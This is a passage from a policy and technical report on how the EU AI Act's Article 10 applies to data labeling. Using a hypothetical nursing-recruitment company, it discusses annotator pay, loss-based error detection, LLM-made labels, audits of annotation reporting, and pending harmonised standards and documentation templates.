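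The weakest step in the argument is the claim that bad conditions cause errors. In the second Rädsch study, about 20% of the images labeled through Mechanical Turk showed deliberately careless work, compared with none from the companies, whose annotators were employees in shared offices. That seems to support the claim, but the researchers say they paid the crowdworkers fairly, so decent pay alone didn't prevent careless work. The companies also charged less, between 24.5% and 81.5% of the Mechanical Turk cost. The researchers had checked that all four companies offered good working conditions, so the study can't show what happens at a company that doesn't.

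The counterargument is that the Act regulates products, so annotators' pay and hours belong to labor law, and abuses by foreign suppliers belong to supply-chain law. Article 10 protects the people on whom a system is used, such as job applicants. Paying annotators badly would not breach it if their labels were accurate, and it could even encourage closer surveillance of annotators if that reduced errors.

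The reply is right about the Act, but those other laws leave large gaps. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, covers only platform work performed in the EU. The EU's supply-chain due diligence directive covers only very large companies, and its duties don't apply yet. A Venezuelan who labels applications for a German start-up would get little protection from either directive.

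Article 10 can still apply to working conditions that demonstrably affect labels. Suppose the nursing-software company pays €0.15 per application. An annotator who takes one minute per application earns €9 an hour, but one who spends five minutes on a difficult application earns at a rate of €1.80 an hour. This rewards guessing on difficult applications, where the company most needs care. The company could pay for time instead, or pay the same for an "unclear" answer as for any other. Either change would be easy to defend as a data-quality measure.

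## What changes when models produce or check the labels?

A provider can also use a model for some of the annotators' work. In recent experiments, language models labeled some kinds of text more accurately than most people did, and far more cheaply. Models can also find wrong labels in datasets too large for people to check, but they tend to miss mistakes they learned from those labels.

Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical AI. Much of the evidence therefore comes from an industry to which Article 10 doesn't directly apply. The paper reports what individuals said but not how many agreed, and its account of checking labels with a model comes mainly from one engineer.

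Most of the study concerns other data problems. Participants struggled to trace a car's mistake to the data behind it when a single network turned camera images into driving commands. An AI agent's stored memory could become corrupted, and nobody was responsible for it. One participant thought it was impossible to know which of a language model's training data were legal. Another participant's crash records lacked the most severe crashes because the impact destroyed the recording hardware.

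### How a model finds wrong labels

The engineer's team works with laser-scanner data in which annotators have marked road lanes. Its automatic script can't tell when a lane marking is in the wrong place, and there are too many markings for people to check. The team therefore uses its own model:

1. It trains the model on the existing labels.
2. It runs the model over all the data and calculates the loss for each item. The loss is high when the model gives the existing label a low probability.
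3. It treats an unusually high loss as a sign that the label is wrong.
4. It has those items relabeled and trains the next model on the result.

This works well for accidental errors. Suppose an annotator of nursing applications overlooks a valid licence and marks a strong applicant "unsuitable". Thousands of similar applicants are labelled "suitable", so the model might give "unsuitable" a probability of 5%. The loss is then −log 0.05, or about 3.0, compared with about 0.1 for a label that the model gives a probability of 90%.

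Now suppose that 1,000 of the company's 10,000 labels are wrong. Of these, 700 are random slips. The other 300 have a single cause: the annotators believed that licences from a certain country were invalid, and marked every qualified applicant who had one "unsuitable". The model learns that this kind of licence means "unsuitable", so these labels have a low loss. If the company reviews the 1,000 items with the highest loss and corrects every error it sees, the result might look like this:

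| | Wrong labels at first | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Licence mistake | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 660 | 340 |

The error rate has fallen from 10% to 3.4%, but the licence mistake now accounts for 79% of the remaining errors, up from 30%. The next model will probably still learn this mistake. Repeating the check won't help much, because the new model will also classify most labels with this mistake as normal.

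### How many errors do such checks miss?

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, measured this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They changed 20% of the training labels, then examined the 20% of items with the highest loss at the end of training. This check missed 12.6% of the wrong labels when the changes were random, and 49.3% when all the changed labels in a class were switched to the same other class. On four sets of labels with real errors, it missed 16% to 44%.

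Pickler and colleagues got better results by averaging the model's predictions over the whole of training and comparing the score of the existing label with that of its strongest rival. This reduced the 49.3% to 17.7%, but still missed 13% to 35% of the real errors. They also had models check only items they had not been trained on. This didn't help consistently, and for one method the share of missed errors in the patterned test rose from 29.6% to 47.3%. A likely reason is that the items the model did train on contain the same mistake.

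Even that patterned test was easier than the licence example, because 80% of the labels in each class were still correct. In the licence example, the training data contains no correct labels for qualified applicants from that country.

To find such a mistake, a company needs some labels from a source that doesn't make the same mistake. CoNLL, a dataset for teaching models to recognise names in text, has an error of this kind in that many sports teams are labeled as locations. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022) describes a method that looks for the training labels that contributed most to this error, after somebody notices a model making it on new examples. For the nursing software, a few dozen applications from the country in question might be enough to start with, if someone who knows the licensing rules judges them.

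A language model can also review the labels. In *Taurus* (Hu and Sharma, 2026), a language model reviewed automatically drawn outlines of the aorta, the body's main artery, on CT scans. In the first version, its review improved the main score on only two of six datasets, and its judgment of whether a case needed a human only weakly predicted failure. Models trained on this version's labels did much worse than models trained on human labels.

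The final version ran automatic checks for particular errors and then gave the reviewing model a multiple-choice question, such as which of three outlines fit an aneurysm. On 38 test cases, the median overlap with human labels rose from 0.65 to 0.81 after review, where 1 is perfect. Hu and Sharma had studied earlier results on those cases while designing the final version, so the gain may be smaller on other cases. Still, the model seems to have reviewed labels much better when the software specified what to look for.

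### When do errors in pseudo-labels matter?

Suppose the nursing-software company has labels for only 2,000 of its 10,000 applications. It could train a model on those, let the model label the other 8,000, keep the labels the model gives a probability above 95%, and train a second model on everything it has kept. A higher threshold would let through fewer wrong labels but would keep mainly the easy cases. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) estimated that having models draw boxes around objects cost about 1/100,000 as much as an annotation service, but found that agreement with human labels fell sharply when the threshold was too high.

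Some of the practitioners Gopinath and colleagues interviewed were relaxed about pseudo-labels. The engineer with the lane markings said that, for training large general-purpose models, it was enough for most labels to be good. Another participant applied different standards to training and validation data. A third worried about "an infinite loop of models training on their own data". But one trusted the distances in computer-generated scenes more than outdoor measurements, because the software that draws a scene has the exact distance to everything in it.

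Wrong pseudo-labels can do more damage when they follow a pattern. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to answer questions such as which department should handle a message, using 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labeled. Changing 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Changing the same number to the answer most easily confused with the correct one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

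Language models' errors tend to follow patterns. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to sort books, products and web pages into categories, then compared how its errors and the same number of random errors affected models trained on the labels. GPT-4o-mini put *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East", for instance, when the dataset's label was "World". On a set of history books with about a third of the labels wrong, a model trained on the labels with random errors was 82.4% accurate, compared with 83.2% for correct labels. With GPT-4o-mini's errors, accuracy fell to 66.5%. Its errors did more harm than random ones on nine of the ten datasets.

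The errors were also hard to find. Kim and colleagues used the average loss to separate wrong labels from correct ones, and scored between 56% and 60% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so current ones should make fewer errors. But nothing in these results suggests that the remaining errors would be random.

Two models can make the same mistake, just as two people can. Khan and Misri kept an example only if a second pass chose the same label without seeing the intended answer, but this can't remove errors that both passes make. Using a different model helps, but perhaps less than expected. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a Llama model and a Gemma model made many of their errors on the same documents. The researchers gave both models the same instructions and compared them with the same reference labels, so flaws in the instructions or labels may partly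 explain the overlap.

### Are language models better annotators than people?

On some tasks, models can now label more accurately than most human annotators. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared 73 people with more than 40 combinations of model and settings on whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, referred to people in general or meant one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. Only one person did better, with 95.7%, and a majority vote of the annotators with a background in language or linguistics reached 86.2%. Hartmann's own labels served as the correct answers, and the test excluded truly ambiguous comments.

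People and models also made different errors. The best model had most trouble with "they" for one specific person, while people had most trouble with its general use. Some of the people's errors exposed a fault in the instructions, which classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural although another rule pointed to the general category. Many annotators followed the other rule, and their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. The models were more likely to follow the instructions as written. A provider that replaces all its annotators with models may therefore get more consistent labels but never learn that its guideline contradicts itself.

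In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained some classifiers on human labels and others on GPT-5.2 labels to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, plus about $6 for filtering, while 3,800 human training labels cost $316. When tested against human judgments, classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels did considerably better than those trained on human labels. However, they had over six times as many training examples, and each human training label came from only one person.

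The wording of the task made a big difference. GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of comments as hostile when it was asked first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed the group negatively. When it was asked a single overall question, it marked 30.2%, and the advantage over human labels disappeared. Several of the model variants flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. A provider that changes one prompt can therefore change thousands of labels in the same direction.

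Models trained on human labels can still outperform those trained on the same number of model-made labels. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) trained four models on 1,497 labels of each kind, and those trained on human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Using all 11,451 model-made labels, which cost less than $0.70 in total, reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which covers accounting rules, human labels gave better results for rules that appeared in training and model-made labels gave better results for new ones, but the differences were within the margin of error.

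In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), all the models did poorly on several rare kinds of error. People mostly agreed with each other more than with the models, with exceptions including mistranslations and major errors, where Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) concluded that neither human nor model labels were good enough for evaluative language, such as praise and criticism, because annotators disagreed too often for anyone to train a classifier on the results.

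When a person and a model disagree on a label, either may be wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 items that the best models had apparently got wrong and found that annotators had mislabeled a significant portion of them. The review didn't cover items on which person and model agreed, so it couldn't find mistakes they shared.

People and models can also work together. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a language model found examples that annotators had overlooked in large batches. Annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own, because people who see a suggestion first tend to follow it.

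### What does Article 10 imply, and what should a provider record?

Article 10 applies equally to labels from models and labels from people. A provider can't excuse a wrong label by saying a model produced it, but it doesn't have to use human labelers either. If a model makes fewer errors on a particular task, the requirement that data be free of errors "to the best extent possible" could even be an argument for using the model.

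Article 10(2)(f) refers to outputs that influence later inputs. This covers a company whose current software labels the applications on which it will train the next version. It arguably also covers loss-based checking, because the model's outputs determine which labels people reconsider. Whether it covers a separate language model is less clear, because that model's outputs are not those of the high-risk system. This makes little practical difference, since the provider must examine its data for bias wherever the labels came from. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a model may perform worse for certain linguistic styles or demographic groups. For instance, a model might give lower scores to nurses whose applications contain grammatical mistakes.

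One language model shouldn't label both the training set and the test set, for the same reason that one group of recruiters shouldn't. Hakimi and colleagues had people label their test set and an independent expert relabel 120 of the items. The expert agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them.

A random sample is worth checking as well as the suspicious items. After the correction in the licence example, a random sample of 400 labels would contain about 11 of the 270 remaining licence errors. Reviewers would recognise these errors only if they knew the licences were valid.

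To explain model-made labels properly in its technical documentation, a provider would need to record roughly the following:

- the model's name and exact version, and when the provider used it
- the full instructions, the settings, and any other information the model could look up
- whether the model is an earlier version of the system, or learned from the same labels
- which labels came from a model alone, which a person confirmed, and whether that person saw the model's answer first
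- the threshold for accepting a label, and what happened to items that fell below it or received no valid answer
- the model's error rate on a random sample that people labeled independently, for each class and, where possible, for each relevant group of applicants
- if a model checked the labels, how it chose the suspicious ones, how many people reviewed, and how many they changed

The exact version matters because, as Hartmann notes, companies may change their commercial models without telling users, so the same prompt may produce different labels in 2028. A provider can avoid this problem by using a saved copy of a model with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K3, the best model in Hartmann's test.

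## Where does labeling practice fall short of the Act?

The clearest shortfall is in record-keeping. Teams often do labeling work that the Act will require, but can't show afterwards how they did it. They also seem to measure error rates less often than Article 10 implies, and some never write down what their labels are supposed to represent. None of this breaches the Act's data rules yet, because they don't apply before December 2027.

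Suppose the nursing-software company has to examine its labels for bias. It falls short if nobody compares how often recruiters marked older and younger applicants "suitable". It also falls short if an analyst makes the comparison but loses the spreadsheet, because the company then has no record of the work. If the spreadsheet survives and shows a difference of three percentage points, the company may still fall short, but the Act contains no rule on whether that difference is acceptable.

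Nearly all the evidence about companies comes from what people said in surveys and interviews. Research papers offer a partial check, because anyone can read what a paper reports about its labels. Three audits have done this on a large scale:

- In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), Geiger, Yu and colleagues examined 164 machine-learning papers about Twitter posts, 74 of which used labels that people had attached for that project.
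- Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people had labeled or written the text.
- Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, covered 2,667 labeling tasks in 1,603 language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025.

### Six duties compared with practice

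| Duty | Provision | What the evidence suggests | Strength of evidence | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the labeling procedure | Article 11; Annex IV, 2(d) | Companies keep scattered records and often write them late; research papers often omit the guideline | Fairly strong: interviews and audits agree | Mostly not recorded |
| Measure and correct errors | Article 10(3); 10(2)(c) and (h) | Companies check samples; few research papers report an error rate | Moderate for research, weak for companies | Often not done; the law sets no threshold |
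| State what a label represents | Article 10(2)(d) | Some datasets lack class definitions, and some annotators don't know the purpose | Weak: individual cases | Not done |
| Examine labels for bias | Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Bias tests are informal and seldom seem to cover labels | Moderate for bias tests in general, weak for labels | The law doesn't settle what is enough |
| Trace labels and keep versions | Article 10(2)(b) and (c); Articles 11 and 18 | Some teams control guideline versions; others can't link a label to a version | Moderate: separate groups of interviewees | Not recorded |
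| Assign responsibility | Article 17(1)(f) and (m) | Technical and legal staff each expected the other to be in charge | Moderate: several interview studies | Not done |

### Describing the labeling procedure

The three audits counted how many papers, or tasks within papers, reported each part of the procedure:

| Reported | Geiger and colleagues | Klie and colleagues | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
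|---|---|---|---|
| Who the annotators were or how the team recruited them | 76% | – | 90% |
| Instructions | 43% (definitions or examples) | 60% (classes, labeling screen or guideline) | 34% (released guideline) |
| Annotator training | 15% | 18% | 19% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 35% | 52% | – |
| Error rate | – | 18% | – |

The three audits' figures for instructions differ partly because each audit counted something different. Their figures for training are all low, although the samples and definitions differ there too.

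A low reporting rate doesn't prove that few teams trained their annotators. If 60% of teams did so and 30% of those mentioned it, 18% of papers would report training, the same share as if 20% did so and 90% of those mentioned it. Klie and colleagues suspect that many more teams trained their annotators than reported it, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues explicitly refuse to assume that an unreported practice didn't happen. This distinction hardly helps a provider meet this duty, because Annex IV requires the description itself, and the file is incomplete without it, however good the procedure was.

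The newest audit used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read the papers. On 72 test tasks, the model matched the researchers' agreed answers 80% of the time, while two people working separately agreed with each other 79% of the time. The people disagreed more about points that papers describe vaguely, including whether a guideline was available, so the 34% figure is less certain than it looks.

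Reporting on annotation improved between 2018 and 2021 and more slowly after that. In 2022 the main language-processing conferences introduced a checklist for authors that covers annotation, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that it immediately and substantially improved reporting. They also found less reporting in papers where people judged a model's output than in papers where people built a dataset. Annex IV has a similar gap, since it mentions labeling procedures for training data but not for testing data.

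The interviews are a second, quite different kind of evidence for the first row of the comparison. Practitioners in Amsterdam's study described records that contradicted one another, and a research engineer told Saeeda and colleagues that datasets sometimes lack information about how annotators labeled them. Neither kind of evidence settles how much detail a regulator will expect, because the Act doesn't specify it.

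### Measuring and correcting errors

Only 18% of the papers with human annotators in Klie and colleagues' sample gave an error rate. Here a missing report is more likely to mean that nobody measured the error rate, because a dataset's creators would want to advertise a low one, although they would also have a reason to leave out a high one.

The published error rates averaged 8.3%, with a median of 6%, and many are imprecise. Most teams inspected only part of the data, and the median sample was 200 items. If 6% of the labels in a sample of 200 are wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. None of the teams gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many picked a round number.

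Besides a large enough sample, an error estimate needs a record of who judged the labels and by what rules. The creators of TACRED, a dataset for recognising relationships mentioned in text, inspected 300 items and estimated that about 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, but the confidence interval around the first estimate reaches only about 10%, so chance in a random sample can't plausibly explain the difference. The two teams probably judged the labels differently.

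Much less is known about companies. Half of the survey's respondents said they verify data accuracy, but that may not include checking labels. Some car-industry teams check 5% or 10% of labels by hand. The same research engineer described a target of 95% accuracy, which annotation companies tried to reach through manual review alone. If the nursing-software company met that target exactly, 500 of its 10,000 labels would be wrong, and the Act doesn't say whether that is acceptable.

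An automatic check may also miss labeling errors that follow a pattern, because a model can learn them. Larson and Leach found that this happened with their scanned documents, where nobody had defined the boundaries between categories. A provider that never defined its classes could run such a check, find few errors, and wrongly conclude that its labels were fine.

### Stating what labels represent

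The evidence for this gap is the weakest, because hardly anyone has looked for it. In Geiger and colleagues' sample, 47% of papers gave no information about the instructions given to annotators, and in another 9% annotators apparently got nothing beyond the question. A clear definition of a label meets only part of Article 10(2)(d), which also covers the assumption behind the label, such as that recruiters' choices are a reasonable measure of ability. None of the three audits checked whether such assumptions were stated.

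Annotators could help spot bad assumptions if they knew what the labels were for. A machine-learning expert at a car supplier said they often don't know, and quoted them as saying they would do better "if we knew what this was supposed to train for". Most of the North American researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed had read through some labels to check that they made sense, but they did so informally and didn't document or publish the results.

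In that last case, providers seem to have done the work without recording it. The gap as a whole still belongs under "not done", because point (d) requires providers to formulate their assumptions, and an assumption that is never stated hasn't been formulated.

### Examining labels for bias

Practitioners do test models for bias, usually with one-off scripts. In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, several interviewees said that fairness fixes rarely had clear acceptance criteria. The Act doesn't set any either, so better engineering can't close this part of the gap.

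A perception expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators had systematically mislabeled whole subsets of objects, such as red cars. An overall error rate can hide such a pattern, and a company will find it only if it compares labels across subsets. If annotators made the same kind of mistake with applicants who have foreign licences, it could fall under Article 10(2)(f).

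Published datasets seldom contain enough information for an outsider to make this comparison. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that only 24% of tasks came with information on how well annotators knew the language. Papers on subjective topics, such as hate speech and stance, reported annotators' backgrounds somewhat more often, but their reporting was no better overall. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) scored the documentation of 16 resources for evaluating models and also found that information about annotators was less consistent. The sample is tiny, but the two scorers agreed on 99% of their decisions, so the result doesn't depend on one person's reading.

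The Act doesn't require providers to collect or publish annotators' backgrounds. A provider that doesn't know who labeled what can still compare the labels given to older and younger applicants, but it can't tell whether any difference comes from a particular group of annotators.

### Tracing labels and assigning responsibility

None of the three audits measured whether datasets had a version history. *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing dataset documentation, includes versioning, along with procedures for removing records and resolving issues. For companies, the evidence comes from interviews. Participants in the Amsterdam study said that individual teams sometimes keep logs, but that these rarely trace the data a model receives back to its original source. Version-controlled guidelines came up in the car-industry interviews, but one head of research couldn't tell which version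 had caused which problem.

Companies do change labels and guidelines, but the record of those changes is missing. The Act doesn't expressly require a history for each label, but Article 11 does require providers to keep their technical documentation up to date. A provider that has relabeled 3,000 applications will struggle to do that if it can't tell which ones it relabeled. Staff memory is a poor substitute for a record when turnover is high, as several car-industry interviewees said it was.

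Article 17 requires the provider to allocate responsibility, so a provider that hasn't done so falls short in practice, not just in documentation. The evidence that responsibility goes unallocated is a set of similar complaints from separate interview studies. In Wang and colleagues' survey, data scientists took part less often in the early stages of a project than in the later ones. If nobody else is in charge of the labels, the people who best understand what a model needs may not see them until they are expensive to change.

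### Practices that already come close

Some companies already do much of what the Act will require. Besides describing the version-controlled guidelines, people in the car industry told Saeeda and colleagues that they have several reviewers verify a task, and that they track errors closely enough to retrain the people who make them. A provider of a high-risk system that did all this and kept the results would have most of what it needs to describe its labeling procedures, and a good part of the evidence it needs on errors.

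Quality management also varies among research teams. Klie and colleagues rated it excellent in about 25% of the papers they reviewed that used human annotators, sufficient in 45% and subpar in 30%. An excellent rating meant the team had done most of the following: labeled in repeated rounds, trained annotators, measured agreement and errors, and inspected the data throughout. One researcher assigned all the ratings, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

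Agreement checks are the most common of these practices, but teams often report them incompletely. About half of the papers that reported an agreement figure did not interpret it, and some described values below 0.3 as "reasonable". In 46% of the labeling datasets, it was also unclear how the team had combined several people's answers into one final label. If the nursing-software company reported only a kappa of 0.64, a regulator would know that the recruiters disagreed fairly often, but not whether the company settled those cases by discussion, by majority vote or by keeping the first label.

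### Why research papers are an imperfect guide to companies

The audits cover published research, mostly on text, and the authors of those papers had no duty under the Act to describe their labels.

Companies might do better than researchers. A company that pays a supplier has a contract, usually a written guideline, and a reason to check what it bought. In about 30% of the papers in Geiger and colleagues' sample, the authors had labeled the data themselves, and two colleagues who share an office may not need a written guideline. A paper also has limited space, while a company can keep an unpublished 60-page description in its files, which an audit of papers would miss.

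There are also reasons to expect companies to do worse than researchers. Researchers know that reviewers will read their account of the labeling, while most companies have no outside readers for their labeling records. The audits also favoured careful work. Klie and colleagues included only papers from leading venues, with a bias towards popular datasets, and call their own results optimistic. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation, which probably favoured authors who took it seriously.

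These sources don't show which effect is larger. The audits show that skilled people who expect scrutiny still leave out basic facts about their labels. These omissions can also affect providers directly, because a company that builds a high-risk system on a published dataset must describe labels it didn't make, and the paper may never have explained them.

### Why a gap is not yet a breach

The data duties don't apply yet, so a company without a labeling record still has time to create one. The survey and the Amsterdam interviews took place before the current deadlines were set, so they can't show how companies are using the extra time.

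Many of the people in these studies will never have to comply with Article 10. Wang and colleagues note that many of the systems they discuss might not be high-risk. The most detailed evidence on labeling comes from car companies, to which the Article doesn't directly apply, so a carmaker that can't trace its labels may have a safety problem but isn't breaching the Article.

Practice may also change as the Act's deadlines approach. Most participants in the *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* interviews said that external pressure, such as audits, legal obligations and the fear of fines, drove their data-quality work. If so, their habits in 2025 don't reliably predict what they will do once fines are possible. Some gaps are harder to close late than others, though. A company can quickly appoint someone to be responsible for labels, and it can measure an error rate as long as it still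 has the data. But it can't reliably reconstruct which instructions an annotator followed in 2025 if nobody kept them.

The GDPR, which already applies, is an exception to all this. Poor records or wrong labels about identifiable applicants could cause legal trouble now.

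## What would close the gaps, and at what cost?

European standards could settle how much label checking is enough, but the standard on dataset quality is unfinished and may not be ready when the first data duties apply in December 2027. Providers can close most of the gaps in their records themselves, and cheaply if they keep the records while they label. Checking the labels takes more work, and its cost depends mainly on how long an expert needs for each item.

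### How harmonised standards work

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are deliberately abstract. According to *Making digital regulation work* (2025), lawmakers left industry experts to make them more specific in voluntary technical standards. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, explains that EU product law has divided the work this way since 1985.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how a standard gains legal effect. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the text. After the standard is published, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law and, if it does, cites it in the Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

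Suppose a cited standard required two annotators to label at least 5% of items independently, and the nursing-software company did this for 500 of its 10,000 applications. An authority couldn't object just because it preferred 10%. A company that ignored the standard could still comply with the Act, but it would have to show that its own method was good enough.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a provider could skip a clause saying that annotators "should" see worked examples. Each standard also has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the Act and lists any relevant legal requirements the standard leaves out.

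The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), calls for standards that cover every element of Article 10, including labeling, with "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. It defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. If the standards apply that definition to labels, providers will have to match established practice but won't have to adopt newly published error-detection methods.

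Under the request, CEN and CENELEC are to cover technical documentation (Article 11) in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, rather than in a separate standard. Providers therefore may not get an official form for describing their labeling.

### Where the two data standards stand

Two standards under development matter most for labels. The first, prEN 18284, will define ways to assess whether datasets are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. In August 2026 that page listed no issued draft. The second, prEN 18283, is further along. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists a draft dated November 2026, which suggests that the public consultation is starting. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from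 Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, gives the same two numbers and listed both standards as under development in July.

Both standards will probably treat labels separately from other data. Davenport (2025), convenor of the group writing them, presented outlines of the drafts in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The dataset standard had one chapter on raw data and another on annotations, with sections on removing bias and on deliberately corrupted ("poisoned") annotations. The bias standard had sections on reducing bias in annotations and on limiting its effects. This separation makes sense because the nursing-software company could have a well-balanced set of applications with biased labels.

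The outlines date from June 2025, may have changed, and don't show how strict the clauses will be. Davenport was still asking for help with measures of bias. The group wasn't working on the exception for sensitive data, partly because it didn't know how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

The quality-management standard gives a rough idea of the timing. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced its public enquiry in October 2025, and the European Parliament's briefing dates the standard's publication to October 2026. At the same pace, the bias standard would appear around November 2027. The Commission would then have about a month to review and cite it before the duties begin on 2 December. The dataset standard would probably come later.

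Under an exceptional measure, CEN and CENELEC can go faster by skipping the final vote if the enquiry goes well, but they then defer the comments they received to the next version. A critic who finds the labeling clauses too vague might have to wait for that second edition. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the quality-management standard went to a vote anyway.

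VDE, a German engineering association that sells consulting on the Act's data requirements, expects the two data standards to be "the first choice for achieving compliance" (*Data requirements under the EU AI Act*, 2026). But a company that plans to start selling in January 2028 has to label its data in 2027 at the latest, so it would be sensible to work from the draft standards and leave time for corrections.

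### ISO standards and Commission guidance

The international series ISO/IEC 5259, on data quality for machine learning, is already available, and part 4 deals with labeling most directly. The scope of part 4's European edition, *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC, 2025), includes guidance on labeling data for supervised learning and on "common organizational approaches" to that work. It applies to data from different sources and, according to the ISO/IEC (2024) listing, does not define specific services, platforms or tools.

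Part 2 contains measures of data quality and guidance on reporting them. CEN-CENELEC's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) lists it as a draft European standard. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but, according to its ISO/IEC summary, does not specify a detailed process, methods or metrics. A company could use part 4 to organise its labeling and part 2 to choose what to measure. None of these parts mentions a maximum error rate in its scope.

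Following ISO/IEC 5259 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Part 4 became a European standard in 2025, but a standard gives that presumption only once it is cited in the Official Journal, and the Estonian standards body's entry for the ISO/IEC original lists "None" under directives or regulations. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report that gives an overview of data standards, provides no presumption of conformity either.

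The Commission is also cautious about ISO texts. Its request for harmonised standards allows them to build on ISO texts only if those texts are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. According to its FAQ, ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, doesn't fit, so the Commission asked for a new quality-management standard. Following ISO/IEC 5259 can still help a provider show that it worked carefully, but the provider would keep the burden of proof.

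Commission guidelines could fill some of the gap in the meantime. The Commission's overview of the Act links to guidelines on the banned practices and on the definition of an AI system, and the 2026 draft guidelines explain which systems are high-risk. None of these explains how thoroughly to check labels. Article 96 requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which would be the natural place to explain this. Until those are published, the Spanish supervisor's non-binding guide goes into more detail on labeling.

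### Two documentation templates

Researchers have designed forms for the technical documentation. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic and colleagues) proposes four "cards", covering the use case, the data, the model and its operation, which developers fill in as they work. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers three open-source templates for data, models and finished applications. The templates refer to one another so that nobody has to describe the same dataset twice.

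| | *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* | *TechOps* |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Drafts of the Act | Final Act, before the 2026 amendment |
| Labels | A data card that builds on earlier cards and datasheets, including one with questions on labeling | A section on annotation procedures and quality checks; fields for annotations, target variables and sources of bias |
| Test | Three use cases; interviews with certification bodies; a poll of employees affected by AI systems | Three worked examples; interviews with 15 people |

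The most relevant test for labels is a worked example in *TechOps*. An online retailer had people label the skin tones of customers in photographs to check whether software that recommends clothing sizes worked equally well for everyone. A reader can learn from the completed template that most of the customers had light skin and that the human labeling may have introduced bias. However, one of the researchers behind the templates had worked on the retailer's fairness study. The example therefore shows that people who know a dataset can describe it, but not that a company could complete the template for labels it had bought or inherited.

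The chart in which Lucaj and colleagues match their template to the Act also probably contains a mistake. It links the annotation section to human oversight, but Annex IV mentions labeling procedures under datasheets. A provider who relied on the chart might look for its labeling description in the wrong part of the file.

Neither template can settle how many errors are acceptable or how much description is enough. The *TechOps* interviewees included researchers, developers, managers and two legal scholars, but none was listed as a regulator or annotator. Brajovic and colleagues consulted certification bodies but deliberately left out company governance, so their cards don't cover who is responsible for labels.

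The *TechOps* data template is designed so that a team can complete it before knowing every use of the dataset. That suits an annotation company or a team building a general dataset. But under Article 10, whether labels are appropriate depends on the specific system's intended purpose, so the provider still has to explain why the labels suit its product. The template is also only a summary, so it can record that two people labeled some of the applications, but not who labeled each one.

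### Records made during labeling

Labeling software can record that kind of detail automatically. For one nursing application, the log might look like this:

| Date | Person | Guideline version | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2027 | Annotator 7 | 1.2 | unsuitable | – |
| 3 March 2027 | Annotator 11 | 1.2 | suitable | – |
| 4 March 2027 | Reviewer 2 | 1.2 | unsuitable | Care-home work doesn't count |
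| 19 May 2027 | Annotator 7 | 1.3 | suitable | New rule: care-home work counts |

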